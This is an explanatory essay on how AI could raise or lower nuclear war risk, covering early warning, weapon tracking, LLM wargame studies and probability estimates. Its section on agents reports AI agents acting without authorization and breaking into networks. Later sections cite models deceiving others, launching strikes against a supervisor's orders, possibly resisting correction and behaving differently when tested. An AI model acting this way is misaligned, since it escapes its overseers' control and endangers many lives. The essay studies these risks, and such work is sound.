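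If AI lets one side find targets and plan attacks faster, the other side's leaders may feel that they have to respond faster, which leaves less time to check for mistakes. Horowitz describes how the fear of losing a war within hours, or of a strike that kills the leadership, could push governments towards launch on warning, in which they fire nuclear weapons after detecting an attack but before it lands. The same fear could lead to pre-delegation, in which leaders authorize lower commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. Both policies protect the ability to retaliate but leave fewer chances to discover a mistake.

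The danger from a mistaken warning differs from state to state. According to SIPRI, Russia and the United States keep nuclear forces ready to launch within minutes. France has no launch-on-warning policy, and China and India usually store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, so these countries would have more time to find the error. But India and Pakistan are neighbors, and a missile between them would arrive much sooner than one that had to cross an ocean. SIPRI suggests that requiring several people to authorize each critical step could reduce the danger from technical failures and misplaced trust.

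### Finding the hidden weapons

AI could also raise the risk of war when it works as intended, by finding the submarines and mobile missiles that a state needs for retaliation. Horowitz describes how drones could watch truck-mounted launchers for long periods while software combined data from many sources fast enough to track the launchers almost in real time. At sea, sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines heading for the open ocean.

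In a hypothetical example, a state has 20 mobile launchers, each with a 50 percent chance of surviving a surprise attack. The chance of losing all 20 is about one in a million. If better tracking reduces each launcher's chance of survival to 10 percent, the chance of losing them all rises to about 12 percent. At that lower survival rate, a state with 100 launchers would still have only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of losing them all. These figures assume each launcher's survival is independent of the others', which would be wrong if an attacker could cut the communications on which all of them relied.

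SIPRI similarly expects large and varied arsenals to stay relatively secure, while smaller forces, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, may become more vulnerable. It also thinks worry about advanced American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up.

A 12 percent chance of destroying every launcher should not tempt an attacker, who would face an 88 percent chance of retaliation. But the government that owns the launchers may find a 12 percent chance of losing its whole deterrent intolerable. In a crisis it might move its missiles out of their bases, give field commanders the authority to launch, or fire first while it still could. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), a paper on competition to build AI that matches humans at every mental task, adds that the mere impression that a rival can find the weapons may be enough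 to provoke such reactions. If so, a tracking system could cause a war even if it didn't work very well.

There are good reasons to doubt that tracking will become good enough to permit a disarming strike. Horowitz notes that an attacker would have to know where all the launchers were at the same moment, pass their positions to its forces and hit the launchers before they moved. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, a truck-mounted launcher moving at 40 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometers of where the attacker last saw it, an area of up to about 1,250 square kilometers. The attacker could try to update the missile's target in flight, but that would require tracking the launcher without interruption while the enemy tries to hide it.

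Submarines are even harder to find, because small underwater drones have little power and signals travel poorly under water. Horowitz thinks that even at known passages, an attacker would need so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve as well as AI. The analysts Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy likewise told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that AI could improve the targeting of nuclear forces, but that physics and countermeasures would limit the gains.

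The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) takes the opposite view, and Horowitz accepts that the danger would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assumed. Countermeasures are a convincing reason to doubt that AI will soon make a large arsenal easy to destroy. They do less to remove the fear of it, because a government cannot find out in peacetime whether its decoys and hiding places would fool a rival's secret system.

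### Forces that react to each other

When both sides automate parts of their conventional forces, each side's system reacts to the other's moves, and neither side can test beforehand how the two systems will interact. Suppose each system answers the other's last move with one 10 percent stronger. At one move a day, the moves take about a week to double in strength, so diplomats have time to intervene. At one move a minute, they are about 300 times as strong after an hour, which leaves people little time to stop the escalation. If each system instead answered with 10 percent less force, the exchange would die out at either speed.

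*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Johnson, 2025) illustrates the danger with two fictional wars over Taiwan. In one, the "2030 Flash War", a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel. China's AI-enabled command systems classify the collision as a deliberate provocation and recommend sending out drones and mobilizing missile defenses. Taiwan's systems classify those moves as aggression and automatically deploy coastal missile batteries. Officers cannot keep up with the recommendations, and 48 hours later there is a limited nuclear exchange.

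The other war, "Operation Island Freedom", begins with a planned Chinese invasion. The AI system on an American ship mistakes a swarm of reconnaissance drones for an imminent attack and fires first. Chinese software then recommends retaliation that includes a limited nuclear demonstration, and the order goes through before the people in charge fully understand the situation.

The early steps in these stories are easy to believe, but the nuclear steps are hard to believe. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, so a nuclear exchange in the "Flash War" would require another nuclear-armed state to join in, which the story does not explain. "Operation Island Freedom" requires a Chinese command system that acts on a nuclear recommendation with almost no human review, but Maas and colleagues found no sign that China's military AI programs were focused on automated nuclear launch. Johnson presents the stories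 as a way to uncover possible paths to war, and they provide no evidence about how likely those paths are.

A more believable link between a fast conventional battle and nuclear war is entanglement, the specialists' term for conventional and nuclear forces sharing equipment. SIPRI gives the example of American early-warning satellites, which detect both nuclear and conventional missile attacks. Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. If an automated force attacked such equipment to win a conventional battle, the other side could conclude that a strike on its nuclear deterrent had begun.

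Horowitz is less worried about speed itself. Nuclear-armed states already plan for the possibility that a conventional war will quickly go badly, and a rapid defeat does not by itself destroy their ability to retaliate. He makes an exception for conventional and nuclear forces that share command systems, where a fast battle looks most dangerous.

### Agents that exceed their authority

An AI agent is a program that selects its own series of actions to pursue a goal. In 2026, AI laboratories reported that their agents had taken actions their developers had not authorized, including breaking into other organizations' computers. A military agent could similarly cause a crisis by taking actions that nobody on its own side had ordered.

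A cyber command might tell an AI agent to find out whether an adversary's air defenses are working. The agent finds that it can do this by breaking into a neighboring network, which also carries warnings of nuclear attack. The adversary notices the intrusion and has to guess its purpose. This is dangerous even if the agent has no access to nuclear weapons, and its operators may learn about the intrusion only from the adversary's reaction.

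After an accidental attack, the state responsible would have to persuade its adversary that the attack was an accident. Horowitz observes that this is especially difficult with software. Investigators can examine the wreck of an aircraft that strayed across a border, but a state would be reluctant to hand over a cyber weapon's code and logs. A deliberate attack followed by an apology would also look much like an accident.

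So far this route rests on an analogy between laboratories and armed forces. An armed force may isolate its networks better than a laboratory does and give its agents fewer permissions, but it may also test them under more secrecy, with fewer outsiders to notice a problem. The same failure could lead to a different and larger catastrophe if future systems became able to resist correction altogether. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how an AI system with the wrong goals might try to gain power and resources because these are useful for almost any goal.

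### Drone swarms and nuclear weapons compared

Public campaigns against military AI have often focused on swarms of small autonomous drones that hunt people. Maas and colleagues doubt that such weapons will soon cause a million deaths, the threshold they use for a catastrophe, mainly because of cost and production limits.

Maas and colleagues start from an estimate by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who has campaigned against killer drones. If a drone costs $100 and half of the drones succeed, an attack that kills 100,000 people needs 200,000 drones, which cost $20 million. Doubling this to pay for delivery gives $40 million. By the same arithmetic, killing a million people would take two million drones and $400 million. For comparison, the chapter puts the cost of an American Minuteman III missile with three nuclear warheads at $48.5 million. They conclude that swarms look somewhat less cost-effective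 than most existing weapons of mass destruction.

They also doubted that enough drones would be built, citing a 2019 forecast that the world would buy only about 2,000 military attack drones in the following decade. That forecast now looks far too low, because the war in Ukraine has since turned small attack drones into a mass-produced weapon. The chapter also mentions that motivated states could build far more, and that the US Navy had discussed how to deal with swarms of up to a million. An attacker would still have to get the drones past any defenses to victims in several regions, which is much harder than building them.

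Nuclear weapons do not require such a build-up. According to the chapter, the American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the targeted countries alone. A swarm attack that killed one million people would have to be 285 times as likely as that war for the expected number of deaths to be the same.

The comparison still supports the chapter's conclusion that the combination of AI and nuclear weapons has the greater potential for global catastrophe, even though the chapter's figures on drone production are out of date. Maas and colleagues allow for possible exceptions, in which drones spread chemical or biological agents, attack nuclear power plants or help a government commit mass killings at home. Such attacks could do much more damage than the drones' own explosives.

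### How AI could make nuclear war less likely

Better warning is the clearest benefit. If AI reduced the false-alarm rate in the earlier example from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, and still caught 99 percent of attacks, officers would see a false alarm about every 19 years instead of every two. Faster detection could also give leaders more time. An American president may have only ten minutes to decide, so two extra minutes would help considerably if the government used them to check the warning instead of planning to launch sooner.

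Horowitz points out that people also make deadly mistakes in war when they are tired, angry or poorly trained, and that software could prevent some of these mistakes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who are generally pessimistic about AI's effect on nuclear stability, concede in a footnote that using AI in decisions could lower the risk if developers trained the systems to be especially reliable or rational.

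AI could also help command networks and weapons survive an attack. CNAS recommends that the United States invest in AI-enabled cyber and space capabilities for defense, partly because an adversary has less reason to attack networks that are hard to disable. Leaders also have less need to send orders early if they expect their networks to work after an attack. Horowitz adds that uncrewed submarines or aircraft could stay out for months and make retaliation more certain for a state with few weapons. However, nobody would be on board to intervene if something went wrong.

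Horowitz thinks many warnings about AI assume that armed forces will act against their own interests. Generals want weapons that work and that they control, and leaders want to keep their options open in a crisis, so both have reason to test AI carefully and not to hand nuclear decisions over to it. This is a fair reply to scenarios in which a state casually automates its arsenal. It is less reassuring about ordinary accidents like those of 1979 and 1980, because commanders then also wanted their systems to work.

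Much of the disagreement stems from different explanations of why no nuclear accident has led to war. According to normal accident theory, serious failures are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly, and extra safeguards can make matters worse by adding complexity. People who accept this theory and think the Cold War ended safely mainly through luck will see almost any added AI as dangerous, while those who credit planning and training will expect the same methods to work for AI. As Horowitz says, there is not yet enough evidence from actual use to settle the matter.

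He suggests that both sides could be right at different times. When a technology is new, people tend to trust it too much, and automation bias is at its worst. After some failures they may trust it too little, even though it has improved, and ignore software that could have exposed a false alarm. With experience, their trust should come to match what the system can do, but armed forces get very little practice with real nuclear attacks. In early warning, slightly too much distrust may be useful because it protects against automation bias.

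Horowitz's main argument is that the more confident a nuclear-armed state is that it could retaliate after an attack, the less it gains from AI that may add speed or endurance but reduces reliability. This may be one reason senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear functions. States that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, have more reason to consider automatic responses. Autocratic rulers may have another motive, because software would reduce their dependence on soldiers who might disobey.

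The argument is plausible, and the Soviet interest in Perimeter fits it well, since Soviet planners feared a strike that would kill the leadership. Russia today fits less well, because it has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals and still wants an uncrewed nuclear torpedo. Horowitz explains this by Russia's weakness in conventional forces, which makes it rely more on its nuclear weapons. The deciding factor is therefore how secure a government feels, which may differ from how many of its weapons would survive.

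If Horowitz is right, the routes to catastrophe are connected. A state that uses AI to hunt a rival's submarines may gain a wartime advantage, but it also gives the rival a reason to automate its warning and launch procedures. If the rival's system then raised a false alarm, the first state would be the likely target.

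## What have experiments on AI and escalation found?

Researchers can't stage a nuclear crisis to find out how AI would change it, so some put AI in charge of imaginary countries and record what it does. Others describe a crisis to people and ask how they would respond to an automated threat or to a machine's advice. The AI in these experiments is usually a large language model, a program trained on huge collections of human writing, like the ones behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

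### Three models in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), from King's College London, reports the best-known experiment of 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

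The two fictional countries loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has better technology and more nuclear weapons, and the other has a much larger army. In each turn, a model first assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then publicly announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time.

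The models chose from 30 options, which ran from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne scored each option from −95 to 1,000 for his analysis but gave the models only written descriptions. The side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a side that got far enough ahead won outright.

Eight of the options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in the tournament. The mildest option any model chose was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times, or in about 7 percent of all moves. After a nuclear-level move, the other side de-escalated only about a quarter of the time.

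GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between games with and without a deadline. It crossed Payne's threshold for tactical nuclear use (strikes with smaller weapons on military targets) in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. The deadline may not fully explain the difference, because the games with a deadline also had different scenarios, including one in which the enemy was about to strike first and one in which it planned to overthrow the government. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

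The first-strike scenario, in which the models were told that the enemy might launch a massive nuclear attack within hours, is the closest to a false warning. In one game, Claude reasoned that the intelligence was uncertain and that acting on it could cause the war Claude was trying to prevent, so its first move was to return its forces to their starting positions. In another game, Gemini ordered an all-out nuclear attack on the fourth turn.

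Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one. Payne prompted that side to consider telling its rival, but no model ever did, and the rivals treated the accidents as deliberate. A real state that did tell its rival would have trouble proving that the attack was an accident.

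### What the 95 percent counts

News reports about the study often mention a figure of 95 percent, but they disagree about what it measures. The headline of King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies it to nuclear signaling, which could be as little as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. On the same page, Payne says that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of games. Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* (2026) also reports tactical use in 95 percent, while Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts tactical use at about 75 percent.

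The paper itself uses the figure for two different counts, each 20 games out of 21. The first counts games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signaling, and the second counts games in which at least one side reached or passed the level that Payne labels tactical use. The exception to the second count was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond signaling in 40 turns. Live Science's 75 percent is close to the 76 percent of games that reached strategic nuclear threats, so Live Science may have confused the two.

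Even the second count may overstate how often a model used a nuclear weapon. The label covers every option numbered 450 or above, including two that are only threats. A model that threatened the enemy's cities without firing anything would score 850 and could count as having used tactical weapons. Payne mentions three times when a model made a strategic threat before either side had crossed the nuclear threshold. Somewhat fewer than 20 games may therefore have included an actual nuclear strike.

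The results for each model are lower than 95 percent, because a game counts if either side crosses the line:

| Model | Nuclear signaling | Tactical level or higher | Strategic threat or higher | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

A single move is also enough for a game to count as reaching the tactical level. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, points out that even the most aggressive model reached that level in at most 11 percent of its moves. But the two sides together made about 31 choices in an average game. If each choice had an independent 10 percent chance of reaching the tactical level, about 96 percent of games would include at least one that did.

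Full nuclear war occurred three times, and the accident rule caused two of them. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and several tactical strikes in the other, and the program raised both to an attack on cities. Only Gemini chose such an attack deliberately. The LessWrong post objects that the accidents could make an action more aggressive but never less, and that Payne's totals for the models include them. The criticism is fair, so GPT-5.2's 14 percent in the table shows very little about what the model would choose. It weakens the finding about tactical weapons less, because Payne quotes private reasoning in which the models argue for using them.

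### Earlier experiments and newer models

Experiments with older models had already found a tendency to escalate. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, which tested five models. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), eight AI agents in that study each ran a country through a simulated 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 options. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no conflict.

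*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five models tested showed statistically significant escalation at the start. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and nuclear strikes were rare. GPT-4-Base escalated the most and was the only model that had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a developer trains a model to give more of the kinds of answers that people rate highly.

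Payne suspects that this kind of training also explains why GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline, although he cannot check this from outside OpenAI. If he is right, the training makes escalation less likely but does not rule it out, since the same model escalated much further when it was about to lose.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China, without any nuclear options. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. The paper's own wording, quoted in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), is milder: the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and change significantly with the scenario. The comparison is valuable because Payne's own study has no human players, so it cannot show whether people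 would have done any better under the same rules.

Newer models still escalate readily. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* cites a 2025 study of 12 models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, in which models deceived others without being told to and sometimes launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Models that reasoned better were no safer.

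Nuclear strikes were rare in Rivera's 2024 simulations and nearly universal in Payne's 2026 ones, but the games were too different to show that models have become more warlike. Rivera's had eight countries, and some of the simulations began in peacetime. Payne's had two nuclear powers already in a confrontation, under rules that rewarded the more aggressive side. To measure a trend, researchers would have to run old and new models through the same game. Payne also expected newer versions, which might behave differently, to replace his three models soon, so his percentages are a poor guide to any later model.

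Small changes in how researchers ask a question can affect a model's answer as much as the choice of model. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites evidence that models make different decisions when someone rewords the description of a crisis or runs the same description again. It also reports a finding from *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. The benchmark's own tests therefore repeat each question and shuffle the order of the answers. A staff officer who asked only once, in one language, could not know whether another wording would have produced the opposite recommendation.

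### How people respond to machines

Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz have studied whether automation makes a nuclear threat more convincing. When a leader threatens a nuclear strike, his opponents may expect him to back out, because carrying out the threat could lead to the destruction of his own country. If he hands the decision to an automatic system in advance, he may no longer be able to back out. Perimeter was meant for retaliation, but a state could use automation in this way to force an opponent to give in.

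The researchers asked more than 100 sitting British members of parliament (MPs) and more than 1,000 citizens to imagine a Russian attack on Estonia, in which Moscow warns that it will launch a nuclear strike if NATO comes to Estonia's defense. In one version, people control the decision to strike, while in the other an automated system will launch the strike if it detects an intervention.

According to a summary of the researchers' article on Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, citizens who read about the automated system were over 13 percent more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and MPs were about 9 percent more likely to support withdrawing from the defense of Estonia. It is unclear from the summary whether these are percentage points. For example, if 40 percent of MPs supported withdrawing when people controlled the threat, a 9 percent increase would bring the share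 to about 44 percent, while a 9-point increase would bring it to 49 percent.

The result for citizens is probably more reliable than the result for MPs. Suppose the researchers had split 100 MPs into two equal groups and asked a yes-or-no question. The margin of error for the difference between the groups would be about 20 percentage points, so a 9-point difference could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 citizens, the margin would be about 6 points, so a 13-point difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. A question with more than two possible answers could give a more precise result for the MPs.

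Schwartz and Horowitz describe the effect as moderate, and most participants did not change their position. MPs also risk nothing by answering a survey, whereas giving up an ally could end their careers. Even so, a moderate effect would give some governments a reason to automate, despite the greater danger of a technical fault starting a war. It would also give them a reason to claim falsely that they had automated, since a rival could not easily check.

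For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI system. The people with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and leveled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make an officer more vulnerable to bad advice than no introduction. However, the participants were ordinary adults answering a survey, and a trained officer with minutes to judge a missile warning might behave differently.

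### Can a game predict a crisis?

Ankit Panda, who studies nuclear policy, and the wargaming expert Andrew Reddie think many commentators have misunderstood what Payne's games measure. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they argue that the purpose of a wargame is to learn how people make decisions under pressure, and that a game between language models provides data about the models but little about a crisis between human leaders. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) also uses such games, but does not claim that the behavior of models directly mirrors that of leaders or states.

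Panda and Reddie also suggest why models escalate. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments add to this imbalance by exaggerating their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, since deterrence depends on it, and voicing their doubts only in private. A model trained on these texts would learn the threats without the doubts. Panda and Reddie admit that they are guessing about how models weigh such material, but their explanation is plausible and would account for the lack of concessions.

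The stakes in a simulation are imaginary, and Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Human players in a wargame don't risk their lives either, but they understand what destroying a city means and may have to defend their choices to colleagues afterwards. Payne's rules also meant that a nuclear attack could win the game. The attacker's forces suffered losses, but a model that gained enough territory won regardless of what had happened to the population.

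The prompts also encouraged escalation. The first-strike scenario included the line "success requires decisive nuclear action", and another scenario mentioned the nuclear taboo, the norm against using nuclear weapons, but added that all options must be considered when the nation faces annihilation. Games with such prompts are poor evidence that the taboo is weak. But these two scenarios cannot account for all the escalation. By Payne's count, eight of the nine games without a deadline also reached the tactical level, and their prompts contained no such instructions, although they did warn that backing down would look weak.

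The models also had to pick one move from a list each turn. They could not ask for a second satellite image, telephone the other leader or wait an hour for better information, as officers did in several real false alarms. A simulation without these options leaves out much of what has prevented accidents so far. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, cites a 2021 study which found that wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use. The format of a game may therefore affect the outcome, whether people or AI models are playing.

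A model may also answer differently when it recognizes a test, and its behavior in an experiment would then be a poor guide to its behavior in a command center. The title of a 2026 paper, *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, points to this problem.

For tail risks, the most serious limit is the number of games. Small experiments can find common behavior, such as refusing to make concessions, but they can easily miss the rare behavior that would do the most damage. If a model would start an all-out nuclear war in one crisis out of 1,000, there is only about a 2 percent chance that it would do so at least once in 21 games. Claude never chose all-out war in its 14 appearances, but a model that chose it 5 percent of the time would have almost an even chance of never doing so in 14 appearances.

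#### From a frequency to a probability

Payne's 95 percent is the share of games that reached a certain level of escalation after he placed two models in a severe crisis and gave them full control. Even thousands of such games would not give the probability of a nuclear war. To estimate a yearly risk, analysts would also have to know how often such crises happen, how likely leaders are to consult a model, and how likely they are to follow its advice.

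Suppose that such a crisis occurs in 2 percent of years, that leaders consult a model in one crisis out of ten, and that they follow a recommendation to use nuclear weapons one time in ten. If the model recommends nuclear use in 95 percent of crises, the yearly probability of nuclear use by this route is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.95, or about 0.02 percent. The first three figures are invented, and changing any one of them tenfold changes the result tenfold. The 95 percent comes from the game, in which the model played a president, so it is a poor estimate of how often a model advising a president would recommend nuclear use.

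The results are still useful to anyone considering buying such a system. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026), but he added that strategists already use such models for advice. GPT-5.2 looked safe in one set of scenarios and dangerous in another, so a buyer can reject a safety test that uses only one kind of crisis, even without knowing the probability of war.

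### Rehearsing the unlikely

Simulations could also affect the people who run them. In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Nazir and Imtiaz worry that planners who repeatedly watch AI simulate an unlikely war will start to see it as normal. In their example, an AI system finds that a pre-emptive strike is the best option in six out of ten simulations, and that result influences how the planners judge real threats.

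This could make false alarms more dangerous, because leaders who overestimate the chance of an attack trust warnings too much, as in the earlier example of the missile detector. Planners who had spent months watching simulated enemies strike first could make the same mistake without noticing that the simulations had raised their estimate.

Nazir and Imtiaz support their argument with a hypothetical case and no data, so it is unclear how strong the effect is. Researchers could test it fairly easily by asking planners to estimate the chance of an attack before and after a series of simulations. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defense think tank RUSI, suggests that AI could have the opposite effect by helping leaders explore many possible crises and see where escalation tends to get out of control. In this view, the greater danger is that leaders are overconfident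 in one simple idea of how a war will go.

Both effects are possible, and which one is stronger could depend on how an armed force presents the results. Planners who read in a briefing that "the enemy struck first in 60 percent of simulations" may treat the number as a forecast. They would be more likely to see how little they can learn about the enemy from it if the briefing also listed the assumptions behind the simulations and showed how the number changed when analysts reworded the prompt.

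## Can the probability be estimated?

No nuclear war has happened in the 77 years since 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second state with the bomb. This record sets only a loose upper limit on the yearly probability of such a war. If that probability is a constant p, the chance of n years in a row without nuclear war is again (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually reject a value of p if it would make the observed record less than 5 percent likely. When the record contains no wars, the highest value that passes this test is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. With n = 77, the limit is about 3.9 percent a year.

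The record is therefore compatible with a yearly probability of nuclear war of either 3 percent or one in a billion. Confirming that the probability is no higher than 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 years without a nuclear war.

The rule also treats all years alike. Decades in which people read the warning screens provide little evidence about a warning system built around AI, so the count would have to start again for that system. After five peaceful years, a yearly probability as high as 45 percent would still pass the test.

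The record could also mislead us because only survivors can examine it. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes an example from physics. Some people feared that a new particle accelerator might destroy the Earth, and physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without doing so. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even if such collisions destroyed most planets, every observer would live on a planet that had survived.

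The bias is weaker for nuclear war because most nuclear wars would leave survivors. Among 1,000 hypothetical histories since 1949, each with a 2 percent risk of nuclear war per year, about 211 would have no war. If a war killed everybody, all living people would be in those 211 histories and would see no war in their past. If it killed half the population, about 35 percent of living people would see no war in their past, although only 21 percent of the histories had none. A war that killed ten million people would hardly bias the record.

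### Close calls and fault trees

Analysts can learn more from the same years by counting the events that might have led to war and estimating how often such events would lead to one. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, counted between one and three serious crises in 50 years and put the probability of nuclear war between the United States and Russia at roughly 1 percent a year. Analysts can agree fairly easily on the number of crises, but the chance that a crisis ends in nuclear war is much harder to agree on because no crisis has ended that way.

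A fault tree breaks an unknown probability like this into the probabilities of individual failures. Engineers who use fault trees for nuclear power plants put the accident at the top and draw underneath it everything that could cause it. If the accident requires two independent failures, they multiply the probabilities of those failures. If either failure is enough, they add the probabilities, which is accurate as long as both are small.

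Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built a fault tree for a war in which American or Russian leaders launch missiles because they wrongly believe the other side has attacked. On the main branch, a false alarm leads to war if it is serious enough for officers to hold a "threat assessment conference", the officers pass the alarm up to the national leader, and the leader orders a launch. American officers held either two of these conferences or none in each year from 1977 to 1983. Other branches cover alarms that officers can't resolve in time during a crisis, and a terrorist nuclear explosion that looks like an attack by the other state.

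The last step is the hardest to estimate. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false alarm that had led a leader to consider an immediate launch, when Russian warning systems picked up a Norwegian research rocket in 1995. For events that have never happened, they started by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updated on the cases in which nothing went wrong. After a single such case, this method gives an average launch probability of one in three, nearly all of which comes from the starting assumption.

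They ran the model 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. In the June 2013 preprint, which differs significantly from the published version, the median result was 0.9 percent a year and the mean was 2 percent. Ninety percent of the results fell between 0.02 and 7 percent, a 350-fold range. These figures assume that leaders might believe a false alarm even in calm times. If leaders would launch only during a crisis, the median falls to 0.3 percent and the range becomes 0.001 to 5 percent, which is 5,000-fold.

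Some of the model's errors probably make its result too high, and others too low. It leaves out many possible failures, but its way of handling events that have never happened tends to overstate their probability. It also assumes that Russian warning procedures resemble American ones and that the false-alarm rates of 1977 to 1983 still apply. NORAD stopped publishing those rates in the mid-1980s.

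When the researchers assumed fewer false alarms, the model's estimate of the risk of war fell proportionally less than the number of alarms. Each alarm that ends quietly is a little evidence that officers handle alarms well. Assuming fewer alarms therefore leaves less of this evidence, which raises the estimated risk from each one.

Fault trees are more useful for comparing policies. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to check a warning, and the model's median estimate would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent. Even if both figures were three times too high, the estimate would still fall by two-thirds. Even so, RAND, an American research organization, found that the United States did not appear to use any method consistently to assess the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

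### Asking people to forecast

Another approach is to ask well-informed people for an estimate. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 110 specialists on nuclear weapons and 41 "superforecasters", people who had made unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. It asked them for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people within a five-year period before 2045.

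The median estimate was 5 percent among specialists, 1 percent among superforecasters, and 10 percent in a separate sample of 401 members of the American public. Estimates also varied widely within each group. The middle half of the specialists' estimates ranged from 1 to 18.5 percent, and the middle half of the superforecasters' from 0.15 to 2.3 percent.

The more worried participants mentioned conflicts between nuclear powers, new military technology and the decline of arms control. The less worried ones relied on the long success of deterrence, and some pointed out that ten million deaths would require a large nuclear exchange aimed at cities. Neither group could test its view against a past case.

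The survey also asked about mistaken launches, using Barrett and colleagues' definition. The median specialist put the chance that one would cause a nuclear explosion before 2030 at 1.3 percent, or about 0.2 percent a year. The median superforecaster put it at 0.1 percent, or about 0.02 percent a year. The fault tree's median is about four times the specialists' estimate and 50 times the superforecasters', even though the survey question covered every nuclear-armed state and the fault tree covered only two.

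The superforecasters' record gives only limited reason to prefer their forecasts here, because most of the evidence that good forecasters beat chance comes from questions that resolved within one to six months, and this question ran for about 21 years. The participants were also disproportionately American, with very few from Russia, China or the Koreas. However, one result suggests caution about the highest forecasts. Williams and colleagues asked everyone to guess what the median specialist would say, and the third of specialists whose guesses were least accurate had a median forecast of 25 percent.

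In an earlier survey, conducted in 2005, Senator Richard Lugar's office asked 79 security specialists how likely a nuclear attack was anywhere in the world within ten years. The median answer was 20 percent. No attack occurred in that period, but this is only weak evidence against the forecast, which implied an 80 percent chance of no attack. Barrett and colleagues think the survey's design pushed the answers upward.

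| Source | Event | Yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | Any nuclear war | 0 to 3.9% |
| Hellman | US–Russian nuclear war, any cause | about 1% |
| Barrett and colleagues | US–Russian war by mistake | 0.9% (0.02–7%) |
| Barrett and colleagues, crises only | US–Russian war by mistake | 0.3% (0.001–5%) |
| Lugar survey, 2005 | Nuclear attack anywhere | 2.2% |
| Williams and colleagues, specialists | More than 10 million deaths | 0.24% (0.05–1%) |
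| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths | 0.05% (0.01–0.1%) |

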